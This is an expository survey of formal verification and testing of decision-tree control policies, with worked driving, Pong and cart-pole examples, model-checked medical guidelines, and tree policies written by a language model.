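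Checking a single tree means solving one small problem per leaf, so the 769-node Pong tree needs at most 385. A random forest is much harder to check, because the checker must consider combinations of paths, one from each tree. With 25 trees of depth 20, there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Many are impossible, since one tree can require a value of at most 0 where another requires more than 5. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote a tool that discards these impossible combinations as it runs. It could handle forests of this size that used few measurements, but struggled with those that used many.

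They also warn that the checker must store numbers with the same precision as the software it checks. The threshold 0.1 is very slightly larger in a common 32-bit format than in 64 bits, so a measurement between the two values takes a different branch in the proof than in the car.

### How close a state is to a different action

Sensors are never exact, so it helps to know how large an error has to be before it changes the action. Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state if the action stays the same whenever no measurement changes by more than ε. The largest such ε is the distance to the nearest state with a different action. They calculate it with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Let c be the current state. For each leaf with a different action, the program looks for the closest state s that reaches that leaf:

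Minimise ε, subject to

- δₙ · s[n] ≤ δₙ · tₙ for every node n on the path to the leaf
- |sᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every measurement i

Here tₙ is the threshold at node n, and s[n] is the value of the measurement that the node tests. The sign δₙ is 1 if the path takes the "at most" branch and −1 if it takes the other. The first line makes sure that s reaches the leaf, and the second keeps every measurement within ε of its current value. The smallest result across all these leaves is the distance. (The published formula has "max" instead of "min" and lacks the sign in front of the threshold, so it would not give the closest state.)

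When each node tests one measurement, a leaf is a box, and its distance is the largest amount by which any measurement falls outside the box's limits. This is easy to calculate by hand.

At a gap of 31 m, the driving tree keeps speed. The "slow" leaf begins at 30 m and the "brake" leaf at 10 m, so the distance to the nearest different action is 1 m. A sensor that reads 1 m too low changes the action.

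At a gap of 9 m, the distance is also 1 m, but a reading that is too high makes the car brake far too weakly. A tester therefore needs to check both the distance and the action that the error leads to.

With several measurements, the units matter too. The Pong state mixes positions with speeds, and the same ε applies to both. It is more useful to divide each measurement by the largest error its sensor is allowed to make. Take the tree that CART grew from the driver's log, which brakes only if the gap is at most 30 m and the speed is above 10 m/s. At 33 m and 8 m/s, it keeps speed. To make it brake, the gap would have to read 3 m too low and the speed just over 2 m/s too high at the same time. If the sensors are accurate to 2 m and 0.5 m/s, these errors are 1.5 and 4 times the allowed maximum. The distance to the nearest braking state is the larger figure, 4, so no allowed error changes the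 action.

No policy with more than one action can be robust everywhere. As Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out, some states always lie right next to a boundary between two outputs, where the smallest error can change the output. A sensible specification would therefore require robustness only in states where the wrong action would be dangerous, and allow either action near the other boundaries.

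### How this compares with neural networks

Bastani and colleagues calculated the distance for five randomly chosen Pong states. Each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds on the 769-node tree, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They then used Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, to calculate the distances for a neural network at the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its distances were accurate only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

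This comparison dates from 2018 and was not quite like-for-like. The researchers trained the network for Reluplex separately, so the two programs analysed different policies.

Verifiers for neural networks have improved since. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists more than a dozen methods, including Marabou, which extends Reluplex. Some methods search directly for an input that leads to an unsafe action. Others calculate limits on what the network can output for a whole region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, these methods split the region and try again. According to the survey, checks of single decisions are the most mature part of the field, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Some newer methods avoid this by giving a probability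 that the action is safe instead of a proof.

Trees therefore still have one clear advantage over neural networks, because an engineer can estimate from the number of leaves how long a check will take. The 2018 timings are a poor guide to how much faster checking a tree would be than using a current network verifier.

### Faults in written medical guidelines

Computer scientists have also applied formal checks to guidelines that doctors use. The best-documented attempt is Protocure, a European project. According to its *Project objectives*, the project is based on the premise that a medical protocol resembles a computer program, since both consist of instructions for what to do in particular circumstances. In a one-year pilot, the researchers translated an American guideline on jaundice in newborns and a Dutch one on type 2 diabetes into Asbru, a language for medical plans. They then translated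 both into the logic of KIV, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs.

Both guidelines had a good reputation, and Dutch general practitioners used the diabetes one every day. Even so, ten Teije and colleagues counted 61 faults in them:

| Guideline | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

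The researchers found all of these while translating the text into Asbru, before they had proved anything. For example, the jaundice guideline lists a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, as a factor to consider, but does not define "rapid". The guideline is also meant for healthy newborns, which by its definition excludes babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours, yet it recommends a blood test for these babies.

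The proofs revealed other problems. Another medical body had published quality criteria for jaundice care, one of which allows at most one bilirubin measurement after light treatment ends. When the researchers tried to prove that the guideline meets this criterion, they found a counterexample in which doctors observe the baby for more than 24 hours after treatment and may take two measurements. The proof succeeded after they added three assumptions, including a 24-hour limit on observation. Medical experts agreed that the assumptions hold for most newborns.

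One of the successful proofs shows how little a proof can establish. The Asbru version of the guideline includes the goal that intensive light treatment lowers bilirubin by at least 1 mg/dl within four to six hours. KIV proved, in more than a thousand steps, that the plan meets this goal. But under the plan, doctors also stop the treatment if the level does not fall, so the goal can't fail while the treatment continues. The proof would therefore hold even if the light had no effect on bilirubin.

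Three medical experts then judged how serious the faults were. They considered most of the jaundice faults clinically minor, although one expert saw some as a sign of careless design. They rated about half of the diabetes faults very serious, and one of those extremely serious. The exercise took more than a year of one person's work, which is a lot for two guidelines, although much of that time went into developing the method.

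These proofs were about properties of one disease and its treatment. *Checking the quality of clinical guidelines* (2008) describes another approach, in which researchers write down requirements that any good guideline should meet, such as avoiding redundant prescriptions, and check a particular guideline against them.

### A proof that accepted an impossible threshold

In *Transforming Medical Best Practice Guidelines to Executable and Verifiable Statechart Models*, Guo, Ren and colleagues applied a more automatic method to a simplified treatment for cardiac arrest. They drew the treatment as a statechart, a diagram of stages and the transitions between them, which doctors can run and comment on. Their software then converted the statechart into timed automata, which are mathematical models that include clocks. The model checker UPPAAL can search every possible run of such a model.

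Medical staff supplied two safety rules. Doctors may use the defibrillator only if the heart has a rhythm that a shock can correct and the patient's airway and breathing are normal. They may give epinephrine only if the blood pH is above 7.4 and the urine flow is above 12 mL per second. The researchers also checked that the model could reach each treatment, because an "only if" rule is automatically true of a treatment that is never given.

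The model passed every check. To test the method, the researchers lowered the urine threshold in the treatment from 12 to 9 and left the safety rule unchanged. UPPAAL reported a violation and gave the sequence of stages that led to the wrong injection. This shows that the method can catch such a mistake, but the only fault it found was the one the researchers had introduced.

The original threshold is also wrong. A flow of 12 mL per second is about 43 litres an hour, while a healthy adult produces one or two litres a day. No real patient could meet the condition, so anyone who followed the procedure literally would never give epinephrine. The proof succeeded because the same number appears in both the treatment and the safety rule. The model could still reach the injection because it allowed a flow that no person can produce.

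What a model leaves out may cause similar problems. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2018) note in *Model and Integrate Medical Resource Availability into Verifiably Correct Executable Medical Guidelines* that most guideline models assume the necessary resources are available. If a ward has run out of a drug, a proof that the guideline prescribes it correctly is of little help.

### Whether people notice errors in rules they can see

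The urine threshold was visible in a diagram designed for doctors to read. This counts against the common argument that people will spot a model's mistakes if they can see how it works.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The participants estimated apartment prices with a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Both groups received the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

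People who saw the formula with two features were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

The model was a weighted sum rather than a tree, and estimating apartment prices is not much like treating patients, so the results may not apply to clinicians reading a short flowchart. They do show that predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing that the output is wrong. The study with 231 participants mentioned earlier measured only prediction, so its result in favour of trees is weak evidence that readers would notice a dangerous leaf.

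A team that relies on human review could test how well the review works by planting faults, much as Guo and colleagues did for the model checker. If reviewers find only six of ten planted faults, they have probably missed some of the real ones too. Reviewers might also find more faults when shown specific cases, such as a patient with a given age, blood pressure and urine flow, than when shown a diagram of the whole tree.

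### Different trees from almost the same data

Even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a learned tree, because a small change in the data can produce a very different tree. CART first split the driver's log on whether the gap was at most 30 m. Suppose the log had missed moment E, when the driver kept speed at 28 m/s with a gap of 42 m, and instead contained a moment when the driver braked at 27 m/s with a gap of 40 m, with the other five moments unchanged.

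The best question about the gap now has an impurity of 0.4, while "Is the speed at most 22.5 m/s?" has 0.25, so it becomes the root. A second question, "Is the gap at most 14 m?", completes the tree.

| | Tree from the original log | Tree from the altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes if | gap at most 30 m and speed above 10 m/s | speed above 22.5 m/s, or gap at most 14 m |
| Correct on its own log | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
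| Correct on all seven moments | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Gap 2 m, speed 9 m/s | keeps speed | brakes |
| Gap 100 m, speed 30 m/s | keeps speed | brakes |

The trees are equally accurate on these moments and equally easy to read, but each makes a serious mistake that the other avoids. The first drives on when the car is almost touching the vehicle ahead, and the second brakes at high speed on an open road. Someone who saw only one tree might take its first question to be the most important factor in the driver's decisions, although a single moment in the log determined which question came first.

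Real datasets are much larger, but the same thing can happen wherever two questions have nearly equal scores, and a different choice near the root changes everything below it. The checks in this section therefore apply to one particular tree, and a team that retrains its policy on new records has to repeat them. The team can also use this instability to find decisions that the data do not settle, by training several trees on random samples of the same data and listing the states in which they disagree. An engineer or clinician can then examine those states first.

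## Proving that a sequence of tree decisions stays safe

A tree can pass every check on single decisions and still cause a crash a few seconds later. A proof that rules this out has to cover the tree together with the car and the road. Researchers have completed such proofs for small trees in simple simulated systems. In their calculations, they have also found failures that thousands of ordinary test runs would probably miss.

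### The safety question

A policy is safe up to horizon n if every run from S₀, the set of permitted starting states, stays inside a chosen safe set for n steps. Some specifications instead require every run to reach a goal by step n, and others require both.

One unsafe run is enough to refute a safety claim, but a proof has to cover every starting state. If gaps and speeds can take any value, there are infinitely many starting states, so a computer can't simulate them all.

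Suppose the invented driving tree runs every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary car 59 to 61 m away. "Safe" means the gap stays above zero. There are two main ways to determine whether it does.

### Unrolling the steps into one formula

The first method, bounded model checking, writes all the steps down as a single logical formula. For each step t, let gₜ be the gap, vₜ the speed and aₜ the braking rate. The tree contributes three conditions:

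- If gₜ ≤ 10, then aₜ = 6.
- If 10 < gₜ ≤ 30, then aₜ = 1.
- If gₜ > 30, then aₜ = 0.

The laws of motion contribute two equations, which hold as long as the car is moving:

- vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − 0.1aₜ
- gₜ₊₁ = gₜ − 0.1vₜ + 0.005aₜ

The formula joins these conditions for every step with "and". It also adds the starting states (59 ≤ g₀ ≤ 61 and v₀ = 20) and the failure condition, gₜ ≤ 0 for some t up to n. A solver searches for numbers that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they describe a complete run that ends in a crash. If it shows that none exist, the tree is safe up to step n.

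For n = 30 the formula has no solution, so the tree is provably safe for three seconds. For n = 31 it has one, such as a start at 59 m. The three leaves allow 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, sequences of actions over 31 steps. A solver can discard most of them early, because a car that has reached the 10 m leaf can't return to the 30 m leaf while the other car is stationary. But the formula still grows with every step.

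### Pushing a set of states through the tree

The second method starts with the whole set S₀ and calculates all the states that the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. Each result is a reachable set, and the exact update is

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Sᵢ }.

Each leaf j of a tree covers a box of states Rⱼ and gives one action aⱼ, so the same update becomes

Sᵢ₊₁ = ⋃ⱼ f(Sᵢ ∩ Rⱼ, aⱼ).

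In words, the program cuts the current set along the tree's thresholds, applies each leaf's action to its own piece, and collects the results. For the first 1.5 seconds of the example there is nothing to cut, because every gap is above 30 m. Then the set of gaps runs from 29 to 31 m, and the threshold divides it:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 to 61 | 20 | keep speed |
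| 1.5 | 29 to 30 | 20 | slow |
| 1.5 | above 30, up to 31 | 20 | keep speed |
| 1.6 | 27.005 to 28.005 | 19.9 | slow |
| 1.6 | above 28, up to 29 | 20 | slow |
| 2.5 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 19.0 | brake up to 10 m, otherwise slow |
| 2.5 | 10.4 to 11.4 | 19.1 | slow |

Both pieces reach the 10 m threshold at about 19 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², the car then needs 19²/12, or about 30 m, to stop, but it has at most 10 m. Every run from this starting set ends in a collision at about 16 m/s (57 km/h), between 3.0 and 3.2 seconds after the start. The calculation covers infinitely many starting gaps with a few pieces.

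The sets in this example are simple enough to track exactly, but the program usually has to enclose sets in simpler shapes. At 1.6 seconds, the smallest box around both pieces has gaps from 27.005 to 29 m and speeds from 19.9 to 20 m/s. It includes a car with a gap of 27.005 m that is still doing 20 m/s, although no run leads there. Such extra states can't make the program miss a real crash, but they can cause a false alarm. A verdict of "safe" is therefore a proof, while an "unsafe" one needs a concrete run to confirm it.

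### A repair that removes the crash and ruins the tree

At a gap of 30 m, even the tree's strongest action comes too late. The car needs 20²/12, or 33.3 m, to stop from 20 m/s, and it can travel another 2 m before the next reading, so the braking threshold must be at least about 35.3 m. Raising it from 10 m to 36 m is enough. With the new threshold, the same calculation shows the car stopping 0.7 to 2.7 m short of the stationary one from every starting gap between 59 and 61 m.

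The new threshold makes the "slow" leaf unreachable, just as the mistyped 40 m did. It also makes the tree useless in ordinary traffic. Suppose the car is following another vehicle at a comfortable 25 m, with both doing 15 m/s. The tree brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds, until the gap exceeds 36 m. The car is then doing 3 m/s and keeps that speed indefinitely, while the traffic around it continues at 15 m/s. A driver behind it would be in danger, but the specification covers only the gap in front.

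No threshold on the gap alone can work in both situations, because the gap a car needs depends on its closing speed, the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. A car closing at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to avoid a collision, while a car closing at zero needs almost no gap. The designers would have to add closing speed to the state and repeat the proof with more variables. Even for stationary traffic, 36 m is enough only at about 20 m/s, since a car travelling at 25 m/s needs 52 m.

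### Early proofs for Pong and a balancing pole

In 2018 Bastani and colleagues used the unrolling method on trees that VIPER had distilled from neural networks. They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they built a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. Its state has five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. A 31-node tree averaged the maximum score over 50 games.

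The researchers used induction to show that this tree never loses, however long the game lasts. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within a fixed number of steps, the same reasoning applies again from that point. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for the trip down and back. A proof over 40 steps would then cover a game of any length.

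The solver, Z3, found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers examined this run, found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added a question at the root that selects a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses, and that the original tree never loses if the paddle is one unit longer. Each check took under five seconds. A failed proof does not by itself determine whether to change the tree or the machine, which for a car could mean fitting better brakes.

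Their other safety proof was much weaker. A tree with a single question kept a pole upright while its cart moved to the right, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for ten steps. The proof uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly vertical. With a control period of 0.02 seconds, as in Schilling and colleagues' version of the task, ten steps last a fifth of a second.

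Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, which means that the pole settles upright rather than just staying above a certain height. The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falling as the system moves. The first tree had a perfect score, but neither it nor its teacher was stable. The researchers therefore distilled a classical controller into a new tree that has a linear formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they calculated that the pole settles from any state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of the goal.

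That calculation uses only the formula of the leaf that contains the goal, and takes the part of the stable region that lies inside that leaf. In general, the proof should also show that runs starting in this part never leave the leaf, because a run that crosses a threshold comes under a different formula.

### Time limits, and what happens between readings

The inductive proof for Pong works without a time limit, but no method can do this for every tree policy. Schilling and colleagues proved that without a limit, the safety question for tree policies is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This holds even in the simplest kind of system, where each action alone fixes how fast every measurement changes. Such a system can simulate any computer program, so a general method for checking trees would also answer questions about programs that no algorithm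 can answer in every case.

With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete in these simple systems, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known method is fast in all cases. If a tree has ℓ leaves and runs k times, the set method may have to track up to ℓᵏ pieces, though particular trees can be much easier than this worst case.

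Checking safety only when the tree runs can also miss a failure between runs. For example, in the version of the driving tree that runs once per second, a car that is 2.5 m behind another vehicle and 3 m/s faster brakes at 6 m/s². One second later the gap is 2.5 m again, but halfway through it was 1.75 m. A specification that requires a gap of at least 2 m would appear to be satisfied at both checks.

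Schilling and colleagues therefore calculate the states the system can enter during each control period as well as at its end. They tested the method on trees distilled from neural networks. The running times in their results table differ from those in their text, so both appear here.

| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof shows | Time in the results table | Time in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
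| Quadrotor drone | 177 | reaches the goal without leaving a corridor | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart and pole | 5 | pole stays within an angle limit for ever | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, a two-part pendulum | 7 and 9 | free end reaches a target height | 101 and 113 s | 100 and 112 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s | 16 s |

The mountain car runs in discrete steps, and the other systems run in continuous time. The cart-and-pole proof holds for unlimited time because the set of reachable states stops growing. Once every state at the start of a control cycle lies inside a set that the program has already explored, later cycles can't add new states. Some safe systems never reach this point. In the first driving example, the car falls 3 m further behind every second, so the gap keeps growing even though the car is in no danger of a collision.

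Other researchers had already verified a neural network on the quadrotor task. They had to split the starting states into 16 parts, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes to verify. Verifying the tree did not require splitting the starting states. The comparison favours the tree, but the two calculations are about different policies.

Trees also have a disadvantage in a closed loop, because a tree can give very different actions on either side of a threshold and so split a set of states. A neural network usually gives similar actions in similar states, which tends to keep the set together. Schilling and colleagues found that the running time of verification depends mainly on how often the reachable sets straddle a threshold, and less on the number of nodes. Leaves with the same action cause no split, and a leaf that no run visits adds no time. They also tried to verify a tree that swings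 the pole up from a hanging position, but failed.

### Using failed proofs to retrain the tree

An engineer who gets the verdict "unsafe" still needs a better policy. König and colleagues use the failed proof itself to produce one. Their method, VESPA, repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the reachable sets until one of them leaves the safe set.
2. Trace the offending states back through the actions that led to them, to a point where the policy may still be able to avoid the failure. For the cart and pole, this means going back ten steps.
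3. Retrain the tree, starting half of the training runs from these earlier states and half from the normal ones, and then verify it again.

On the cart-and-pole task, the tree must keep the pole within about 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. VESPA raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without the special starting states reached at least 85.2, so much of the gain came from further training and from keeping only the trees that verified well. The special starting states mainly saved time, since VESPA got as far in two rounds as the other version did in ten.

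None of the 48 VESPA runs produced a proof for all 200 steps, and 40 ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, probably because the retraining runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts survival up to step 500.

The results for the mountain car were better. None of the 12 original trees could be proved to reach the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. After at most five rounds, VESPA had proved this for all positions in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 without the special starts, and the trees' scores rose slightly. The task contains no hazard, so the policies that König and colleagues call safe are proven only to reach the top in time.

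The most useful finding for testers is that a policy can earn high reward and still fail. König and colleagues' six high-scoring cart-and-pole policies all passed a ten-step check like the one from 2018, but none had a proof of safety for 200 steps. For one of these trees, the researchers sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to a real failure before step 200. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure, and a tester would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

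Part of the shortfall comes from false alarms. At each step the boxes are only slightly larger than the exact sets, but a box that just crosses a threshold produces an extra piece with a different action, and the errors build up over successive steps. The researchers tested this by dividing the part of the starting set that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box could be verified past the original point of failure. For the mountain car, by contrast, 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof contained a run that actually missed the goal.

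### Policies that add up many trees

Some learning methods build an ensemble of trees. Each tree scores every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. An ensemble of 20 trees is much harder to read than one tree, but it can represent more complicated behaviour. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues developed a way to check the safety of such policies over decision sequences of any length in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

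The method sorts states into groups by their answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. It links one group to another if the policy's action can lead from at least one state in the first to one in the second. If no chain of links connects a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy never reaches an unsafe state. A chain may be a false alarm, however. Suppose the groups for the original driving tree depend only on the gap. A car that starts in the "above 30 m" group at 5 m/s stops with more than 17 m to spare, but a chain still leads from that group to a crash because the groups ignore speed and the links also include the movements of fast cars. The program then adds a question, here about speed, and rebuilds the groups.

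Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver designed for tree ensembles, to decide whether a link exists. It was at least ten times as fast as two general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems. The ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural networks they imitated, and made decisions of similar quality. Most of the test problems were planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, so these speeds may not carry over to vehicles.

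A later paper by many of the same researchers, *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, includes a driving task. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues first search for unsafe runs by simulation. They then look for the fault in each run, which is the decision that leads from a state where safety is still possible to one where it may not be. In the paper's example crash, the car brakes late, at 10 m, but the fault is the earlier decision to keep speed at a gap of about 34 or 35 m, after which no available action can prevent the collision.

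The program then makes the smallest changes to the scores at the ensemble's leaves that cause the policy to choose a different action in every faulty state. On the Follow Car task, the original ensemble was unsafe from 22.4% of the starting states. After repairing 2,224 faults, the researchers found no unsafe runs from 10,000 starting states that they had not used for debugging. When they instead overruled the policy only in the exact states where it had failed, the share stayed at 22.4%, because these patches did not fix the surrounding states.

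The attempt to prove the repaired Follow Car policy safe ran out of memory, so the evidence for its safety comes from testing. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of starting states could still be unsafe. The researchers did prove the repaired policy safe in six of their other benchmarks.

### What every proof assumes

All these proofs need a model of how the system responds. Marzari and colleagues note that checks over several steps require known dynamics, or at least reliable limits on them. The 36 m threshold is safe for a car that brakes at 6 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s², the car needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the proof does not cover this case. Engineers can look for a proof that holds for every braking rate between 3 and 6 m/s², but the reachable sets then grow faster and false alarms become more common.

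This is a bigger obstacle in clinical care. To verify a tree that adjusts a blood pressure drug every morning, someone would have to specify limits on how much each dose could change each patient's blood pressure by the next day. Limits wide enough to cover all patients might make it impossible to prove anything useful, while narrower limits would exclude the unusual patients who most need protection.

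The successful proofs also involve few variables. The mountain car has two, the cart and pole four, and the quadrotor six. Each additional variable adds a dimension in which the sets can spread and split. König and colleagues ran out of memory with four variables, on a processor built for large AI workloads. A proof for a car in traffic would need variables for every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, and assumptions about what each might do.

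The proofs also assume that the tree receives the true state. If the gap sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m, the engineer has to prove safety for every reading within 1 m of the true gap, and the 36 m threshold is no longer sufficient. At a true gap of 35.2 m, the sensor might read 36.2 m, so the car would keep its speed for another tenth of a second and have only 33.2 m left, which is too little to stop. Errors in recognising objects, such as failing to see the stationary car, have no such simple limit.

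Finally, a proof covers only the written specification. It would not show how the tree with the 36 m threshold behaves in moving traffic unless the specification also required a reasonable speed.

### Why a proof about the tree does not cover the network

A safety proof for a tree distilled from a neural network does not cover the network. If a team deploys the network because it performs better, a single decision that differs from the tree's can take the network into states that the tree never reaches.

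Farooq and Iqbal used a proof about the tree to derive a worst-case bound on the network's probability of failure. Let p be the verified probability that the tree fails, ε the share of decisions on which the two policies differ, and H the number of steps. The network's probability of failure is then at most p + Hε, because the policies can differ at any step and the bound assumes that every difference leads to failure.

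For their simulated drones, ε was 0.021 and H was 200, so Hε is 4.2. The bound is worthless here, as the researchers say, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. They calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, against a limit of 1%. To guarantee that the networks also stay within that limit, ε would have to be at most 0.007/200, or 0.0035%. Even perfect agreement on all 20,000 test decisions would not show this, because under the 3/n rule, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.015%.

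Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks directly. In 10,000 simulated episodes, the networks had a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' rate. This is useful evidence, but it comes from sampling, and it would have been just as valid without the trees.

The figure for the trees is an estimate because the researchers checked the drones two at a time and modelled the others' behaviour from recorded runs. They put the worst-case error from this step at 1.68 percentage points for seven drones. They also state that the total would remain well below 1%, which can't be right because the error alone exceeds 1%. They do not claim that their results are guaranteed upper bounds.

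A tree's failures don't necessarily carry over to its teacher. The Pong tree missed the ball in one run, and the original network did not share that failure, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other failures.

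## Testing driving policies in simulation and on roads

Nobody has a model of traffic that is both realistic and simple enough for the proofs in the previous section. Engineers therefore test driving policies mostly by running them, first in simulators and then on roads. A simulator can run thousands of trips overnight without harming anyone, but its results depend on how the simulated drivers behave. Road tests avoid that problem, but a test fleet would need decades to measure how often the rarest and worst crashes happen.

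### Decisions that trees and rules make

Self-driving car software usually works in stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, prediction estimates where they are going, planning chooses what the car should do, and control sets the steering, throttle and brakes. Neural networks normally handle perception. Researchers have tried decision trees and written rules for the other three stages.

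Many rules for car following build on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets the car's acceleration a:

- a = A · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]
- s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(AB))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the closing speed. A is the maximum acceleration, B a comfortable braking rate, s₀ the minimum gap and T a following time. The car brakes when the gap s is much smaller than the desired gap s\*.

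Suppose the minimum gap s₀ is 5 m, the time headway T is 1.5 s, the maximum acceleration A is 3 m/s² and the comfortable deceleration B is 2 m/s². For a car travelling at 15 m/s behind another at the same speed, the desired gap is 27.5 m. For a car approaching a stationary one at 20 m/s, it is about 117 m. The invented driving tree used a single threshold for both situations, and no value worked for both.

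IDM deals only with the vehicle ahead. Changing lanes, crossing junctions and guessing what other drivers intend need further rules, and most research on decision trees for driving is about these tasks.

### Trees with a formula at each leaf

A tree with one fixed action per leaf can only brake in steps. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) presented Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*. These trees have a short linear formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. For example, a leaf for gaps under 30 m might set the braking rate to 0.3 times the closing speed. The car would then brake at 3 m/s² when closing at 10 m/s, and would keep its speed when the gap is constant.

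The designers decide how many measurements each formula may use, and training selects which ones. Each inner node tests a single measurement. The method trains the hard tree directly, as the later method SYMPOL does.

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, compared decision-tree policies with neural networks on four simulated driving tasks. In one, the car must stay in a curving lane. In the others, it shares a ring road or a figure-of-eight with simulated human drivers and must keep the traffic flowing smoothly. Higher scores are better, but scores can't be compared across tasks.

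| Task | ICCT, fixed actions | ICCT, two measurements per leaf | Tree distilled with DAGGER | Best of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 374 | 459 | 395 | 478 |
| One-lane ring | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.5 | 121.8 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,249 | 1,240 |
| Figure-of-eight | 1,004 | 1,089 | 1,114 | 1,104 |

The formulas helped most in lane keeping, where steering has to vary smoothly. The paper's headline claim is that ICCTs beat neural networks by up to 33%. That figure compares the multi-lane result with the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. ICCTs lead the best of the three by about 3%. The tree is still much smaller, with 205 adjustable numbers to that network's 3,266.

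Paleja and colleagues also simulated a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, where the car had to join from a ramp, drive past other traffic and leave by a later exit. They ran each policy ten times. A tree with four leaves and two measurements per leaf had the highest reward, 911, with no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. A four-leaf tree with one measurement per leaf attempted 30 unsafe lane changes and had a reward of 859. The largest neural network had a higher reward than that, 897, despite one collision. Average reward is therefore a poor measure of safety, even when it includes penalties for dangerous driving.

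Ten runs are also very few. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% per run, by the exact formula behind the 3/n rule.

In a study with 34 participants, people worked out a policy's output more accurately and much faster from an ICCT than from a neural network. They did equally well when the tree was written out as a paragraph. Practice did not help, and accuracy was highest on the first attempt. The tree's only physical test was a demonstration with 14 robots in a laboratory.

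In *Can you trust your autonomous car?* (2021), Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, with safety distances built into the training. They then distilled the network into a decision tree and reported that the tree was safer than the network. They also proved that the policy avoids all catastrophic events, but the proof relies on a linear approximation of the car's motion, like the one in the ten-step proof for the balancing pole.

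### A driving tree written by a language model

More recent work uses language models to write the tree. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ADRD*, divided the job between three roles, all of which they gave to OpenAI's o3-mini model:

1. The planner receives a description of the road, the traffic rules and a driving style, such as "conservative". It writes tactics in plain language, each with a condition for its use and a priority.
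2. The coder turns the tactics into a decision tree in the programming language Python.
3. The tree drives in a simulator. After a collision, the summariser receives a record of the vehicles' movements, decides whether the tactics or the code were at fault, and suggests changes. The planner and coder then try again.

The finished tree controls the vehicle without the language model. It stays fixed, so an engineer can read and test it before use.

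Zeng and colleagues tested ADRD in highway-env, a simple highway simulator. Once a second, the tree chose to speed up, slow down, keep going, or move one lane left or right. The slowest possible speed was 20 m/s (72 km/h), so the car often had to change lanes to avoid a collision. They compared ADRD with DiLu, which uses a language model for every decision, and with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average time each method drove safely over 20 random scenarios.

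| Traffic | ADRD | DiLu | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 4 lanes | 25.2 s | 23.0 s | 10.9 s |
| Hard, 5 lanes | 16.8 s | 16.0 s | 8.6 s |
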